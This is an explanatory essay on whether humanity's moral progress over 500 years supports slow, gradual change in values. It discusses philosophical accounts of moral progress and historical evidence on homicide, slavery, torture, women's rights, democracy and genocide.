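# Does humanity's moral progress over the centuries support slow change in values?

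## What does the argument from moral progress to slow change say?

Moral progress is improvement, by some moral standard, in people's beliefs, their behaviour or what their institutions do. Many people think humanity has made a good deal of it over the last 500 years, and some think the same of the last 5,000. *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by the philosophers Buchanan and Powell, lists the usual examples, including the large reduction in slavery that began with British abolition, the extension of political rights to all adult citizens in a growing number of countries, the end of the cruellest punishments, and the fall in homicide since the Middle Ages.

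Some people reason that because values changed slowly and the result was good, values should go on changing slowly. This conclusion is a form of gradualism, the view that values should change slowly and in small steps and that societies should avoid rapid transitions. The argument from moral progress depends on a long record of improvement, whereas Edmund Burke and later defenders of caution reached gradualism without relying on one.

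For most of the past, according to the LessWrong essay *value evolution*, most people thought that values were decaying, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man. Confidence in improvement rose with the European Enlightenment of the 17th and 18th centuries. Turgot, a minister to Louis XVI, held that humanity was moving towards greater perfection "no matter how slow the movement may be" (quoted in *The idea of progress in the nineteenth century*). Condorcet, inspired by Turgot, wrote his *Sketch* of the progress of the human mind while hiding from the Jacobins. It appeared in 1795, a year after his death, and Baker (2004), in *On Condorcet's "Sketch"*, calls it perhaps the most influential formulation of the idea of progress ever written. Hegel went further and argued that progress towards freedom was the inevitable course of world history. This confidence was damaged by defenders of colonialism,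 who used theories of progress to justify "civilizing the barbarians", as Ruiz de Lira (2024) recounts in *Moral Progress*, and later by two world wars, the Holocaust and nuclear weapons. Theodor Adorno, a German Jewish philosopher who went into exile, concluded that there was no rational basis for believing that progress was even possible. Philosophers have returned to the subject in the last decade or so, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, most of them now defend the much more modest view that progress is possible, local and liable to reversal.

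Turgot's phrase describes progress as arriving despite being slow, whereas the gradualist goes beyond this older belief and thinks that the slowness helped.

### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are morally better than they were 500 years ago, and better than they were 5,000 years ago.
2. The change was slow.
3. Its slowness helped to make it a change for the better.
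4. A rapid transition in values would lack that help.
5. Slow change in values is therefore preferable to rapid change.

The first step, "People are morally better", is already a strong claim because it is an overall judgement. Buchanan and Powell think there is ample evidence that the changes they list occurred, but they treat those changes as grounds for local judgements only. A gain in one place or area of life may come with a loss in another, and there may be no way to weigh the two. The overall judgement also depends on a standard of better and worse, which is a separate question. Even if it is true, each later step needs its own support, because any step can be true while the next one is false.

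Even if people are far better than their ancestors of 1500, the improvement might have come in a few short bursts separated by long periods without improvement. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, believes that the trend towards liberal values has run for millennia but accelerated in the last two centuries, and even in the last 50 years. If so, "slow" describes the average over 5,000 years but not the period in which much of the improvement took place.

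The change might also have been both slow and good without the slowness contributing anything. Hanson's explanation of the trend would imply this. Hanson reports that one of the two main factors by which national values differ rises with average national wealth, and that a nation with an unusual jump in wealth also has an unusual jump in this factor. Hanson takes wealth to be mostly the cause and values mostly the effect. It would follow that values changed slowly in the past because economies grew slowly, and that faster growth would have brought the same values sooner. Hanson uses this explanation to argue against Huemer's view that humanity is gradually learning moral truths, not against gradualism. But it also weakens the case for gradualism, because it explains the improvement without relying on its slow pace.

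Even if slowness helped, a faster process might provide the same benefit. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society changes its values largely by replacing one generation with the next. This takes decades, which leaves time for argument and second thoughts. But van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that other studies suggest adults do change their values, for instance after migration, education or a financial crisis. If adults can reconsider, a society might fit into ten years the deliberation that once took three generations. Whether it could do so depends on what the slowness contributed, and we can't learn that just from observing that past change was slow and good.

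The last inference can also fail. A rapid transition may lack a real safeguard and still be the better choice, because delay harms people. A society that takes a hundred years to abolish slavery, when it could have done so in ten, keeps people enslaved for ninety years longer. Someone who prefers the slower course has to show that the risk of a rapid mistake outweighs that harm, and whether it does may vary from case to case.

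### Change, progress and drift

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating distinct ideas, such as value change and moral progress, as the same. Value change is any lasting shift in what a society holds to be good, right or important, whether for better or worse. Van de Poel describes several forms it can take. A new value may arise, people may come to understand an old one differently, a value may gain or lose importance relative to others, or the number of people who hold it may change. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, reserves the term moral progress for cases in which ethics has "improved" and has not merely "changed".

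Philosophers disagree about what moral progress requires beyond improvement. In *Moral Progress*, Musschenga and Meynen (2017) require the later state to be better overall and causally connected to the earlier one. On their account, an architect who alters a design at random and gets a better house by chance has not made progress in designing it. Buchanan and Powell distinguish a weaker sense of moral progress from a robust one, which requires people to exercise or improve their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. One of their examples is the edict of 212 CE by which the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout the empire. If Caracalla wanted taxes and soldiers, as some historians suspect, the edict was progress only in the weaker sense. The roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates since 1450 may also have begun as progress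 only in the weaker sense, if the main causes were stronger states and growing markets that gave people selfish reasons to keep the peace.

How values improved matters to the argument about slow change. If people improved their values by thinking about them, slower change could plausibly have helped by giving them more time to think. If the improvement was a by-product of taxation and trade, it is harder to see why a slower pace would have made it better.

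Value drift is value change that has no tendency towards the better. (Some authors use "drift" differently. The philosopher Robert Baker applies it to moral change that nobody campaigned for, which may well be an improvement.) *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel 2025) offers a simple model of the difference between drift and change that tends towards the better. In the model, a culture's values can vary on twenty-six parameters, each running from −1 to +1. One parameter might be racial equality, which one society rates at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Random Walk Theory, values change without direction, and people approve of whichever values they end up with. On the Arc of History Theory, each parameter has a best value, and cultures tend to move towards it over long periods, with setbacks.

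Slowness alone does not distinguish progress from drift, because both theories allow change to be slow. Suppose that a value moves by 0.01 every year, up or down with equal chance. Its typical distance from the starting point is the step size times the square root of the number of steps, which is about 0.22 after 500 years and 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, after 2,500 years. A slow process with no tendency to improve anything can therefore move a society's values far from where they began.

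### Speed, size, direction and reversal

The same model helps to separate four properties of a change in values that are easy to confuse when we speak of "slow change". A culture that goes from −0.6 to +0.8 on some parameter has changed by 1.4. Its average speed is 0.28 per century if the change takes 500 years, and 2.8 per century if it takes 50. The size and direction are the same in both cases. The change is for the better if the best value is +0.8, and for the worse if the best value is −0.6.

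Real changes are harder to measure than this, because a verdict about speed can depend on what one measures. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, find that most authors define moral revolutions (large and fundamental changes in a society's moral norms) by their depth but disagree about their pace. Kwame Anthony Appiah describes a moral revolution as "a large change in a small time". Nigel Pleasants thinks that revolutionary change is often slow and piecemeal, and Robert Baker notes that generations may pass between individuals having a new idea and the community changing how it behaves. Klenk and colleagues suggest that part of this disagreement is only apparent, since the preparation can be slow and the change in behaviour sudden. Gradualists may be looking at the decades of campaigning, and radicals at the final few years of the same event.

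A slow change can be harder to reverse than a fast one. A government can repeal next year a decree that it issued this year, but a custom that has become part of law, schooling and family life over two centuries may be almost impossible to remove, and by then few people may want to. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very hard or impossible, and a society could reach it by small steps.

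### Three claims in favour of gradualism

People who recommend slow change can mean at least three different things by it, and these claims need different kinds of evidence.

One claim, the improvement claim, is that the slow historical process tends to improve values. The five-step argument uses this claim, which is the only one of the three that rests directly on the historical record. If people are not morally better than their ancestors, or if the great improvements were fast, the claim loses its support. It also needs a cause of improvement that would keep operating. Huemer, for example, expects the moral beliefs of different societies to converge over time, "if only very slowly", because people have some access to objective moral truths. That would explain a slow improvement, but it does not show that a faster one would have turned out worse.

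Another is the correction claim, that slow change lets people notice mistakes and undo them. This could be true even if humanity had made no moral progress, since a society whose values were drifting would still have good reason to want time to catch its worst errors. History is still relevant, but the useful evidence is narrower. It consists of cases in which a society changed course because it had moved slowly enough to see the harm, compared with cases in which it moved slowly but nobody in power saw the harm or cared about it. The claim also assumes that slow changes stay reversible while people learn their effects, and some do not.

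The acceptance claim, which is more philosophical, holds that people can reasonably accept successors with very different values if small steps link the two. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases conversations about artificial intelligence in which this claim came up. Hanson asks there whether people fear the speed of future changes in values or the kind of change. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an average ancient Greek, after the first shock, would find much to value in the modern world. He thinks most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse most present values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson is less sure, and says they might be troubled that nobody worships their gods, the young talk back to their elders, and romance counts for more than devotion to family. The two agree that most people alive today would at first recoil from the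 world of a billion years from now. Hanson adds that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had enough time to adapt.

Adapting to a change is weaker than reflective endorsement, which is approval by people who have understood the change and thought it through. Approval of each step also doesn't guarantee approval of the overall change. People may accept their children's values, and those children may accept their own children's, even though the grandparents would have rejected their grandchildren's values. The historical record can show that each generation put up with the next, but not whether it was reasonable to do so, and small steps can lead into a bad practice as easily as out of one. A defender of the acceptance claim therefore has to explain what made each step acceptable, apart from its being small.

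## By what standard could one age be morally better than another?

A claim that people are morally better than they were 500 years ago could be about their beliefs, motives, behavior, institutions or how well their lives go. These do not always improve together. Hanno Sauer points out in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that millions of people now take animal rights seriously and have stopped eating meat, which would have baffled almost everyone in the past, yet farms inflict suffering on pigs, chickens and cows on an enormous scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a failure of motivation, since many people who find factory farming hard to justify still buy its products.

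Buchanan and Powell's robust sense of moral progress would exclude some gains in how well people live. Sauer calls an improvement in people's moral concepts or capacities "narrow" progress, and any social change that is welcome from a moral point of view "wide" progress. He wants to count both. If everyone came to agree that slavery was abhorrent but nobody went free, he argues, the new belief would be worthless. Gains that look purely technical also tend to rest on human cooperation. An American's chance of dying by lightning, for example, has fallen thirty-seven-fold since the start of the twentieth century, thanks partly to weather forecasts, medicine and safer electrical systems. Someone who counts only narrow progress should also count only narrow decline, which would leave out climate change, because it is mostly a side effect of innocent activities such as driving to work. In *The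 Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) uses a stricter definition that excludes improvements in the state of the world that do not involve moral agents.

Wide progress is of limited use to a gradualist, however, because medicine could have lengthened lives while values stayed exactly as they were.

### Types of moral progress

Buchanan and Powell start from examples that most readers will accept and sort them into ten types.

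| Type of progress | Example |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid moral norms | Fewer people kill, partly because more of them have internalised a norm that protects strangers |
| Better moral concepts | Blame comes to depend on what a wrongdoer knew and intended, and no longer on mere causation |
| Better understanding of the virtues | Honour comes to mean integrity instead of readiness to answer insults with violence |
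| Better moral motivation | Sympathy extends beyond family and group |
| Better moral reasoning | People see that it is inconsistent to deny women the basic rights that men have |
| Proper demoralization | People stop regarding interracial marriage or lending at interest as wrong |
| Proper moralization | People come to regard duelling, footbinding and torture as wrong |
| Better understanding of moral standing and status | Abolitionists recognise Africans as moral equals |
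| Better understanding of what morality is | People expect reasons for a moral rule, and a command or a custom no longer suffices |
| Better understanding of justice | People accept that they can owe justice to future generations |

The list covers more than the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society counts as mattering morally. For example, a society that stops condemning loans at interest adds nobody to the circle. Buchanan and Powell even think that shrinking the circle can be progress, as when people stop granting moral standing to sacred objects because doing so seriously harms beings with interests of their own. They add that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one.

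Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, gives a more unified account, in which beliefs progress when people better understand the moral concepts they already have, and practices progress when people put that understanding into behaviour and institutions. For example, people who had long believed in equality among men came to see that equality also applies between men and women. Buchanan and Powell object that some concepts were new. The concept of sexual harassment let victims say what was wrong with their treatment and made such treatment easier to organise against. They also complain that Moody-Adams offers no test for telling a new concept from a deeper understanding of an old one. Queloz (2024), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, adds that losing a concept can matter as much as gaining one. A society that no longer sorts children into legitimate and illegitimate has perhaps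 improved in this way.

The disagreement matters for explaining why moral change is slow. If progress needs new concepts, people may have to wait for someone to invent them. If the concepts were there all along, something else must explain the delay. According to Sauer, Moody-Adams's explanation is that people often lacked incentives to examine their practices. *The dynamics of moral progress* disputes the focus on belief and argues that beliefs, institutions and practices change together as social and economic conditions change.

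The words "valid", "better" and "proper" in the list depend on a standard of improvement that the list doesn't supply. Someone who thinks lending at interest is a sin will agree that attitudes have changed, but call the change a decline. In 1977 the philosopher Ruth Macklin suggested one standard, that a society is more advanced if its laws and customs show less tolerance of suffering or more recognition of human dignity. Sauer agrees that these changes are improvements, but points out that this is a moral claim, which needs a defence and can't be established by defining the words "moral progress". Dale Jamieson thinks any plausible measure must count the end of slavery and the reduction of poverty as progress, but concedes that his list of improvements may reflect the liberal culture of his own time.

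### Closeness to moral truth

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. For a realist, one age can be better than another because its beliefs are closer to the truth, or because its people act more as they should. Huemer infers realism from the trend towards liberalism, which he defines as recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Over roughly three centuries, many societies became more liberal in this sense on slavery, torture, war and the treatment of women. Biological evolution is too slow to explain this. Huemer argues that in each generation some people were less biased than their contemporaries and could see that a prejudice was arbitrary. These people tended to become leaders and teachers, so their views spread and society moved closer to the moral truth.

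Sauer believes that moral progress is real but denies that it requires moral facts. He argues that things can improve without getting closer to any truth, as the wheel has since prehistory. He objects to Huemer that reasoning does not explain why the liberal shift came so late, since people have been able to reason for a very long time and some influential people argued against prejudice long ago. Sauer prefers to explain the shift by cultural evolution, the process by which customs vary, spread and die out, which he can do without appealing to moral facts.

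His more unusual objection is that societies agreed on the basics of morality from the beginning, so the convergence that realists want to explain never happened. Realists often suppose that societies started with very different moralities and slowly came to agree. Against this, Sauer cites Oliver Curry and colleagues, who searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral attitudes to seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Sauer concludes that people everywhere regard such behaviour as good. He even thinks this agreement counts against realism, because if realism were true, we should expect a few experts in ethics to know things that most people get wrong, as happens in physics, where there are objective facts to find.

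A realist can accept that the foundations are shared and say that people made their discoveries in applying them. William FitzPatrick, whom Sauer quotes, argues that early humans needed accurate judgements about mushrooms and hunting partners, and that moral judgement is an intelligent extension of this kind of thinking. People discovered that racist voting laws were evil by learning that race is irrelevant to responsible voting and reflecting on what it is to live well. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could likewise agree that cruelty is bad, while the slaveholder was badly wrong about who could be its victim. This seems a good answer to the argument from agreement, but it is weaker as a positive case for realism, because an anti-realist can also say that the slaveholder was misinformed or inconsistent.

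The dispute over moral realism matters less for comparing two ages than one might expect. If realism is true, the claim that the present is better has an objective meaning, but realists must still assess it using the same arguments and considered judgements as everyone else.

### Solving problems and learning from them

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a standard that doesn't rely on moral truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kitcher thinks that ethics arose to deal with "altruism failures", cases where members of a group ignore one another's interests or wishes. Rules compensated for the limits of sympathy and helped groups survive. Moral progress is then "progress from" a problem and needs no final goal. Kitcher treats a situation as a possible moral problem when somebody resents it. A solution is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation,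 with full information and mutual sympathy. By this standard, abolition was clearly progress, because enslaved people resented their condition and would never have endorsed it in such a conversation.

Sauer argues that solving a problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral progress. On one ancient understanding of retaliation, a man could answer the rape of his daughter by raping the offender's daughter. Later law punished only the offender, which was obviously an improvement, but it is hard to name the problem this solved, other than that the old rule was wrong. A government could also solve teenage pregnancy by sterilising all minors, but this would not be moral progress. Amanda Roth, who defends a problem-solving account, replies that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. Kitcher's ideal conversation would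 also exclude the policy, because the minors would object. Both replies work, but only by adding a moral requirement to the idea of solving problems.

Theories based on the social function of morality also have difficulty with those who cannot protest. Buchanan and Powell argue that such theories cannot explain why recognising the moral standing of infants, severely disabled people and animals was progress. Sauer answers that infants and disabled people can have relatives who care about them and campaign for them. That is plausible for human beings, but farm animals have no relatives who can campaign for them.

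In *Progress and Regression* (2025), Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, judges a change by how it comes about. In her view, a society progresses when a crisis leads it to learn from experience and become better at understanding and solving its problems. It regresses when something systematically blocks this learning. Jaeggi starts from regression and describes progress largely as its absence. Defenders of colonialism ranked societies against a fixed picture of the good life, and she hopes her approach avoids doing the same.

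Critics can question whether these changes are good because of the quality of the process. A fall in infant mortality from 40% to almost nothing is good because children live, whether or not anyone became more reflective. Learning can also serve evil. The Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews drew on experience to solve what they regarded as a problem. Jaeggi could reply that such a regime was blocking a deeper kind of learning, but it is hard to explain what makes that learning deeper without appealing to the value of human lives. It is also unclear that her account avoids ranking societies, because if learning is progress, a society that has learned less has made less progress.

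Jaeggi's standard favours slow change only where a society needs time to learn. It may look like the standard most favourable to gradualism, because it counts the manner of change as part of progress, but a society can learn quickly in a crisis or learn nothing in a century of calm.

A more modest approach treats the process by which people came to their values as evidence of whether those values are right. In *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, Charlie Blunden discusses "emancipative" values, which include support for freedom of choice, equality of opportunity and tolerance. Average support for them is three times as high in Sweden as in Nigeria. In a 2020 survey, 94% of Swedes said that society should accept homosexuality, against 7% of Nigerians. A society's material security, education and access to information predict its support for these values better than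 its region or religious tradition does. Nicholas Smyth argues that people with these advantages are also better placed to form justified beliefs, as they are in mathematics and science, and that this counts in favour of the values they tend to hold. His argument doesn't assume emancipative values in order to defend them. But it depends on the analogy with science, and someone might hold that people learn more about morality from poverty, or from life in a small and close community. Dan Lowe proposes to test this on questions where almost everyone now agrees, such as the wrongness of slavery, by finding out under what conditions people came to the right view.

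### What people would endorse, now and then

Karnofsky leaves it to each reader to judge which changes are improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what a future version of himself would think after learning and reflecting more, which is a standard of reflective endorsement. He compares this to taste in art, which he regards as subjective even though people can talk meaningfully about great art.

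By this standard, a society's current values can be wrong, because a person who reflects may come to reject something their society approves of. But different people may reflect carefully and still disagree. Karnofsky accepts a version of this limit. He thinks that he and a reader who considers the growing acceptance of homosexuality a random change simply have a deep disagreement. A comparison of two ages by this standard therefore depends partly on who makes it, unless reflection leads most people to the same conclusions.

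One could instead ask, as Mowshowitz and Hanson did, whether people of the past would endorse the present if they understood it. Their approval would count for more than our own, since they have no stake in flattering us. It matters which people we ask, because a slaveholder and an enslaved person in 1750 might give very different answers about abolition, and the enslaved person would hardly need to be taught modern values to support it. The Blog of the APA essay notes that many people at the time recognised slavery as heinous, and that its defenders were mainly those who profited from it or held false racist beliefs.

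The test is harder to apply to other changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguishes moral reasons that people could have recognised at any time from reasons that became available only through history. He puts the reasons against slavery and against the suppression of homosexuality in the first group. He puts the reasons for freedom of religion and expression in the second, because they depend on modern ideas about the individual's relation to the state. He thinks people in a feudal society could not have grasped them through any amount of reasoning or imagination.

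If Nagel is right, we cannot ask a medieval villager to judge religious freedom without first teaching them much of a modern outlook, and by then we may be consulting someone much like ourselves. Although the villager's actual rejection of religious freedom would not show that it was a mistake, their approval after such an education would not be independent evidence for it. The approval of people in the past is most informative when they would need little education to judge a change, and those are mostly cases of relief from obvious harm.

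### Clear gains and values without a direction

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong makes a similar division, and concludes that improvement and aimless change have happened side by side. He thinks the clear cases of progress are mostly those in which people who were once treated badly are now treated better. Armstrong expects that almost everyone in history would agree that a slave should be freed if the slave would be better off free and society would lose nothing. Most defences of slavery relied either on the claim that some people were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or on the benefits to others.

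On other values, people of the past would have some reason to call us degenerate. They might ask why we hardly see our second cousins, or why we leave it to courts and officials to defend our honour. Learning that courts are fairer and more efficient might not change their minds. Cultures have also balanced pride with humility, and honesty with tact, in many different ways, and Armstrong sees no reason to think that the balance is getting better. He expects benefits to keep reaching more people as knowledge and resources grow, and other values to keep changing in no particular direction.

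An obvious objection is that abolition also traded some values for others. It took from slaveholders something they wanted, and some white Southerners in the United States prized racial hierarchy for its own sake. Armstrong answers that a person who values close families can want them for every family, but a slaveholder cannot want mastery for everyone, because one person's mastery requires another's subjection. This is a real difference, but it persuades only people who already accept that a value should be open to everyone, which committed believers in hierarchy reject.

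Sauer counts one change in the less certain group, the erosion of local community, as a possible loss, but notes that close communities were often oppressive and that people have found other kinds of community to replace them. A fair comparison between two ages would have to include such losses. Armstrong's division also means that a gradualist cannot use the clear gains as evidence that slow change has improved our attitudes to family or honour.

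### Rates, totals and whom to count

People who agree on a standard can still reach opposite verdicts because they count differently. Imagine a country of one million people, of whom 100,000 are slaves. Three centuries later, it has ten million people, of whom 200,000 are slaves. The country has improved a great deal if we judge by the proportion of people enslaved, which fell from 10% to 2%, but it has twice as much slavery if we judge by the total number.

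Each count has merit. A person born into this country at random would be much safer in the later period. But the 200,000 slaves gain nothing from the freedom of millions of others, and each suffers a wrong as serious as any in the earlier period. If we counted only total wrongs, however, an epidemic that killed half the population, slave and free alike, would be an improvement because it would halve the total. Rates avoid this problem and are closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a society has become more moral. Totals are still needed to measure how much wrong there is in the world, and reporting only the rate can conceal that more people are suffering than ever.

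Counting animals may reverse the verdict. Suppose that the same country once kept two million farm animals, mostly outdoors, and now keeps sixty million, mostly in cages. Comparing rates instead of totals no longer helps, because the proportion of animals living badly has also risen. Someone who counts only humans will conclude that the country has improved, while someone who gives serious weight to all sentient animals (those that can feel pleasure and pain) may conclude that it has become much worse, even if both have the facts right.

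Averages can also hide harm. Sauer observes that extreme poverty has declined, but that the very poorest people have often not shared in the gains. This is straightforward progress if the measure is average welfare, but someone who judges a society by the condition of its worst-off members will see much less progress, and perhaps none.

Whether a change counts as moral progress also depends on the starting date. Ending factory farming would be immense moral progress compared with today, as Sauer says, but compared with a time before factory farms, it would mostly repair a harm that people had introduced since.

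## Have people become morally better over the last 500 years?

Over the last 500 years Europeans have become much less likely to kill one another, most governments have stopped using torture as a lawful part of criminal trials, and slavery has gone from an ordinary institution to a crime. The same centuries include the Atlantic slave trade, the conquest of the Americas and the Holocaust. Reaching an overall verdict requires weighing these against each other and distinguishing between changes in law, belief and conduct.

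### Homicide in Europe

The best evidence about conduct concerns homicide. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) estimated the average European rate at 19 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the sixteenth century, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth.

Sweden introduced Europe's first national death statistics in the mid-eighteenth century. For earlier periods, Eisner collected about 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications, which drew on court rolls, coroners' inquests and lists of people banished for killing. Each estimate divides a count of killings by a guess at the population. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides from the previous twenty-five years, or about six a year. If London had 40,000 inhabitants, its annual rate was about fifteen per 100,000. Eisner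 then averaged the estimates for each region and period.

| Homicides a year per 100,000 people | 1500s | 1600–1650 | 1750–1800 | 1875–1899 | 1950–1974 | 1975–1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Netherlands and Belgium | 25 | 6* | 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Scandinavia | 21 | 24 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Germany and Switzerland | 11 | 11 | 8* | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
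| Italy | 47 | 32* | 9 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

*Fewer than five estimates.

The decline seems to have begun in the north-west and spread outwards. Scandinavia started later than England but changed faster, while the district of Palermo in Sicily still had 45 homicides per 100,000 in the early 1880s. Rates of violent crime then rose across the Western world from about 1960 to 1990. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back?* attributes this rise mainly to fights between men in public places. Buchanan and Powell cite a fiftyfold fall since 1450, which is the top of Eisner's range of tenfold to fiftyfold.

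Better medicine explains part of the fall in homicide, because many people who once died of infected wounds would now survive. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern hospitals could have saved most of them. But even if the sixteenth-century rate is halved to allow for this, it is still almost seven times the twentieth-century rate. Most of the decline also came before the late nineteenth century, while medicine could still do little for the wounded.

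The old figures are a more serious problem. In *Hard numbers?*, the historians Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues doubt that the evidence can support a decline in homicide going back to the Middle Ages. They object that researchers have tended to trust high counts and dismiss low ones as incomplete. A famous rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford is based on only four years of records, because the historian who calculated it left out two years with fewer killings. The population figures are also uncertain. An older study gave the English county of Hertfordshire about 12,000 inhabitants in the late sixteenth century, but later demographers put the number at around 58,000, which cuts the county's homicide rate from 4.4 to 1.4.

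Eisner was aware of many of these difficulties, some of which would make the early homicide figures too low. In Amsterdam, perhaps as few as a tenth of homicides led to a suspect appearing in court, so early court records may miss most killings. Schwerhoff and colleagues accept that several well-documented places, including London, Stockholm and Frankfurt, seem to have become less violent during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The dispute is therefore mostly about the Middle Ages and the size of the later fall. If the other English counties need corrections as large as Hertfordshire's, the English decline since 1600 may have been small.

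The decline in homicide was a change in conduct, since the law already treated homicide as a serious wrong in 1500. It was also a European change. The United Nations estimated a worldwide homicide rate of 5.8 per 100,000 in 2021. The rate in the Americas was 15, not far below Eisner's figure for sixteenth-century Europe.

### Torture, execution and religious persecution

In 1500, judges in much of continental Europe could have suspects tortured to obtain confessions. Prussia abolished the practice in 1754, Austria in 1776 and France in two stages in 1780 and 1788. International law now forbids torture everywhere, and few governments openly defend it.

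Conduct has improved less than law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which relies on ratings by thousands of country experts, found that torture of political opponents had become substantially worse in 33 countries by 2025. Nobody knows whether governments torture a smaller share of people now than in 1600, because courts then often recorded their use of torture, while modern torturers have good reason to leave no record.

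Law and conduct changed together on the death penalty. English law listed about 200 capital crimes in the early nineteenth century, many of them forms of theft, and Britain carried out its last executions in 1964. By the end of 2024, according to Amnesty International, 113 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes. The law sometimes changed before public opinion did. When Parliament ended hanging for murder in the 1960s, polls showed that most people in Britain wanted to keep it.

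Religious persecution in Europe got worse before it declined. Courts executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft in the early modern period, most of them after 1560. France granted its Protestants limited toleration in 1598, and Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. England last burned a heretic in 1612, but Scotland hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy in 1697.

Most European states have since written religious freedom into law, and most of their citizens believe in it. But the change is far from universal. The Pew Research Center counted 79 countries and territories with laws against blasphemy in 2019, and in 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, into Bangladesh.

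### Slavery and forced labour

In 1500, slavery was legal in much of the world, although it had become rare in north-western Europe. Today, no country legally recognises the ownership of one person by another. Mauritania was the last to abolish slavery, in 1981. Beliefs have changed just as much, since almost nobody now defends slavery in public.

During the first three centuries of this period, however, Europeans built a slave trade larger than any the Atlantic had seen. The historian David Eltis and colleagues compiled a database of slaving voyages and estimate from it that ships carried away about 12.5 million Africans between 1501 and 1866, of whom about 10.7 million survived the crossing. The numbers rose from under 300,000 in the sixteenth century to 1.9 million in the seventeenth and 6.5 million in the eighteenth. Ships carried another 3.9 million in the nineteenth century, even as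 one government after another banned the trade. The survivors faced a system of slavery that was hereditary and justified by race.

As far as slavery was concerned, Europeans were morally much worse in 1790 than in 1500. Abolition was therefore partly the repair of a harm that had grown within the same 500 years, but abolitionists also went on to attack slavery in places where it was far older than the Atlantic trade.

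Forced labour continues despite laws against it. The International Labour Organization, with two partner organisations, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, including 3.9 million whose own governments forced them to work. It defines forced labour as work done involuntarily and under threat of a penalty, so the figure covers debt bondage, some prison labour and forced commercial sexual exploitation.

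It is misleading to compare the 27.6 million people in forced labour with the number transported in the Atlantic slave trade. The first figure is more than twice the second, but it counts people held at a single time, while the second counts people transported over three and a half centuries. Many victims of forced labour escape it within months or years, whereas most enslaved people in the Americas had no legal way out and passed their status on to their children. The share of people affected is also much smaller than in the old slave societies, at about one in 290 worldwide compared with one in eight in the United States in 1860.

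### Women's legal standing and political rights

Under English common law, a married woman's earnings and most of her movable property belonged to her husband. Parliament gave wives control of their own property in stages, mainly in 1870 and 1882. In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Swiss women could not do so until 1971. It was 1991 before English courts fully rejected the doctrine that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife.

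These changes in law came with a large change in belief, at least in richer countries. The laws can be reversed, as in Afghanistan, where the Taliban have barred girls from secondary school since returning to power in 2021. Changes in conduct inside the home are harder to trace, because for most of the period courts did not treat much of husbands' abuse of their wives as a crime, and so did not record it.

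Political rights show a similar long gain and a recent loss. No state in 1500 let all its adults choose their government. Nord and colleagues estimate that half of the world's population lived in democracies in 2005, but only 26% at the end of 2025. They find that the level of democracy is back to where it was in 1978 when countries are weighted by population, but only to where it was in 1995 when every country counts equally. The weighted measure has fallen back further because several of the countries that have declined are very large.

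Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. This drop is partly an effect of sorting countries into categories. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of it, and they all changed category at once when India fell below the threshold for a democracy. On the continuous scale that Nord and colleagues use, the population-weighted average has fallen by 30% since its peak in 2003. That is a serious reversal, but it has undone only part of what people gained after 1500.

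### Conquest and genocide

The population of the Americas may have fallen by as much as 90% in the century and a half after 1492. Diseases from Europe and Africa caused most of the deaths, but war, enslavement and forced labour killed many others and left the survivors less able to withstand epidemics. Much later, under King Leopold II of Belgium, agents of the Congo Free State took hostages and killed people to force villagers to collect rubber. Estimates of the resulting population loss range from about one million to more than ten million. Between 1904 and 1908, German forces in what is now Namibia killed perhaps 80% of the Herero people and half of the Nama.

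Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews between 1941 and 1945. The Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians in the late 1970s. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. These killings happened after the European Enlightenment, and Germany was one of the best educated countries in the world.

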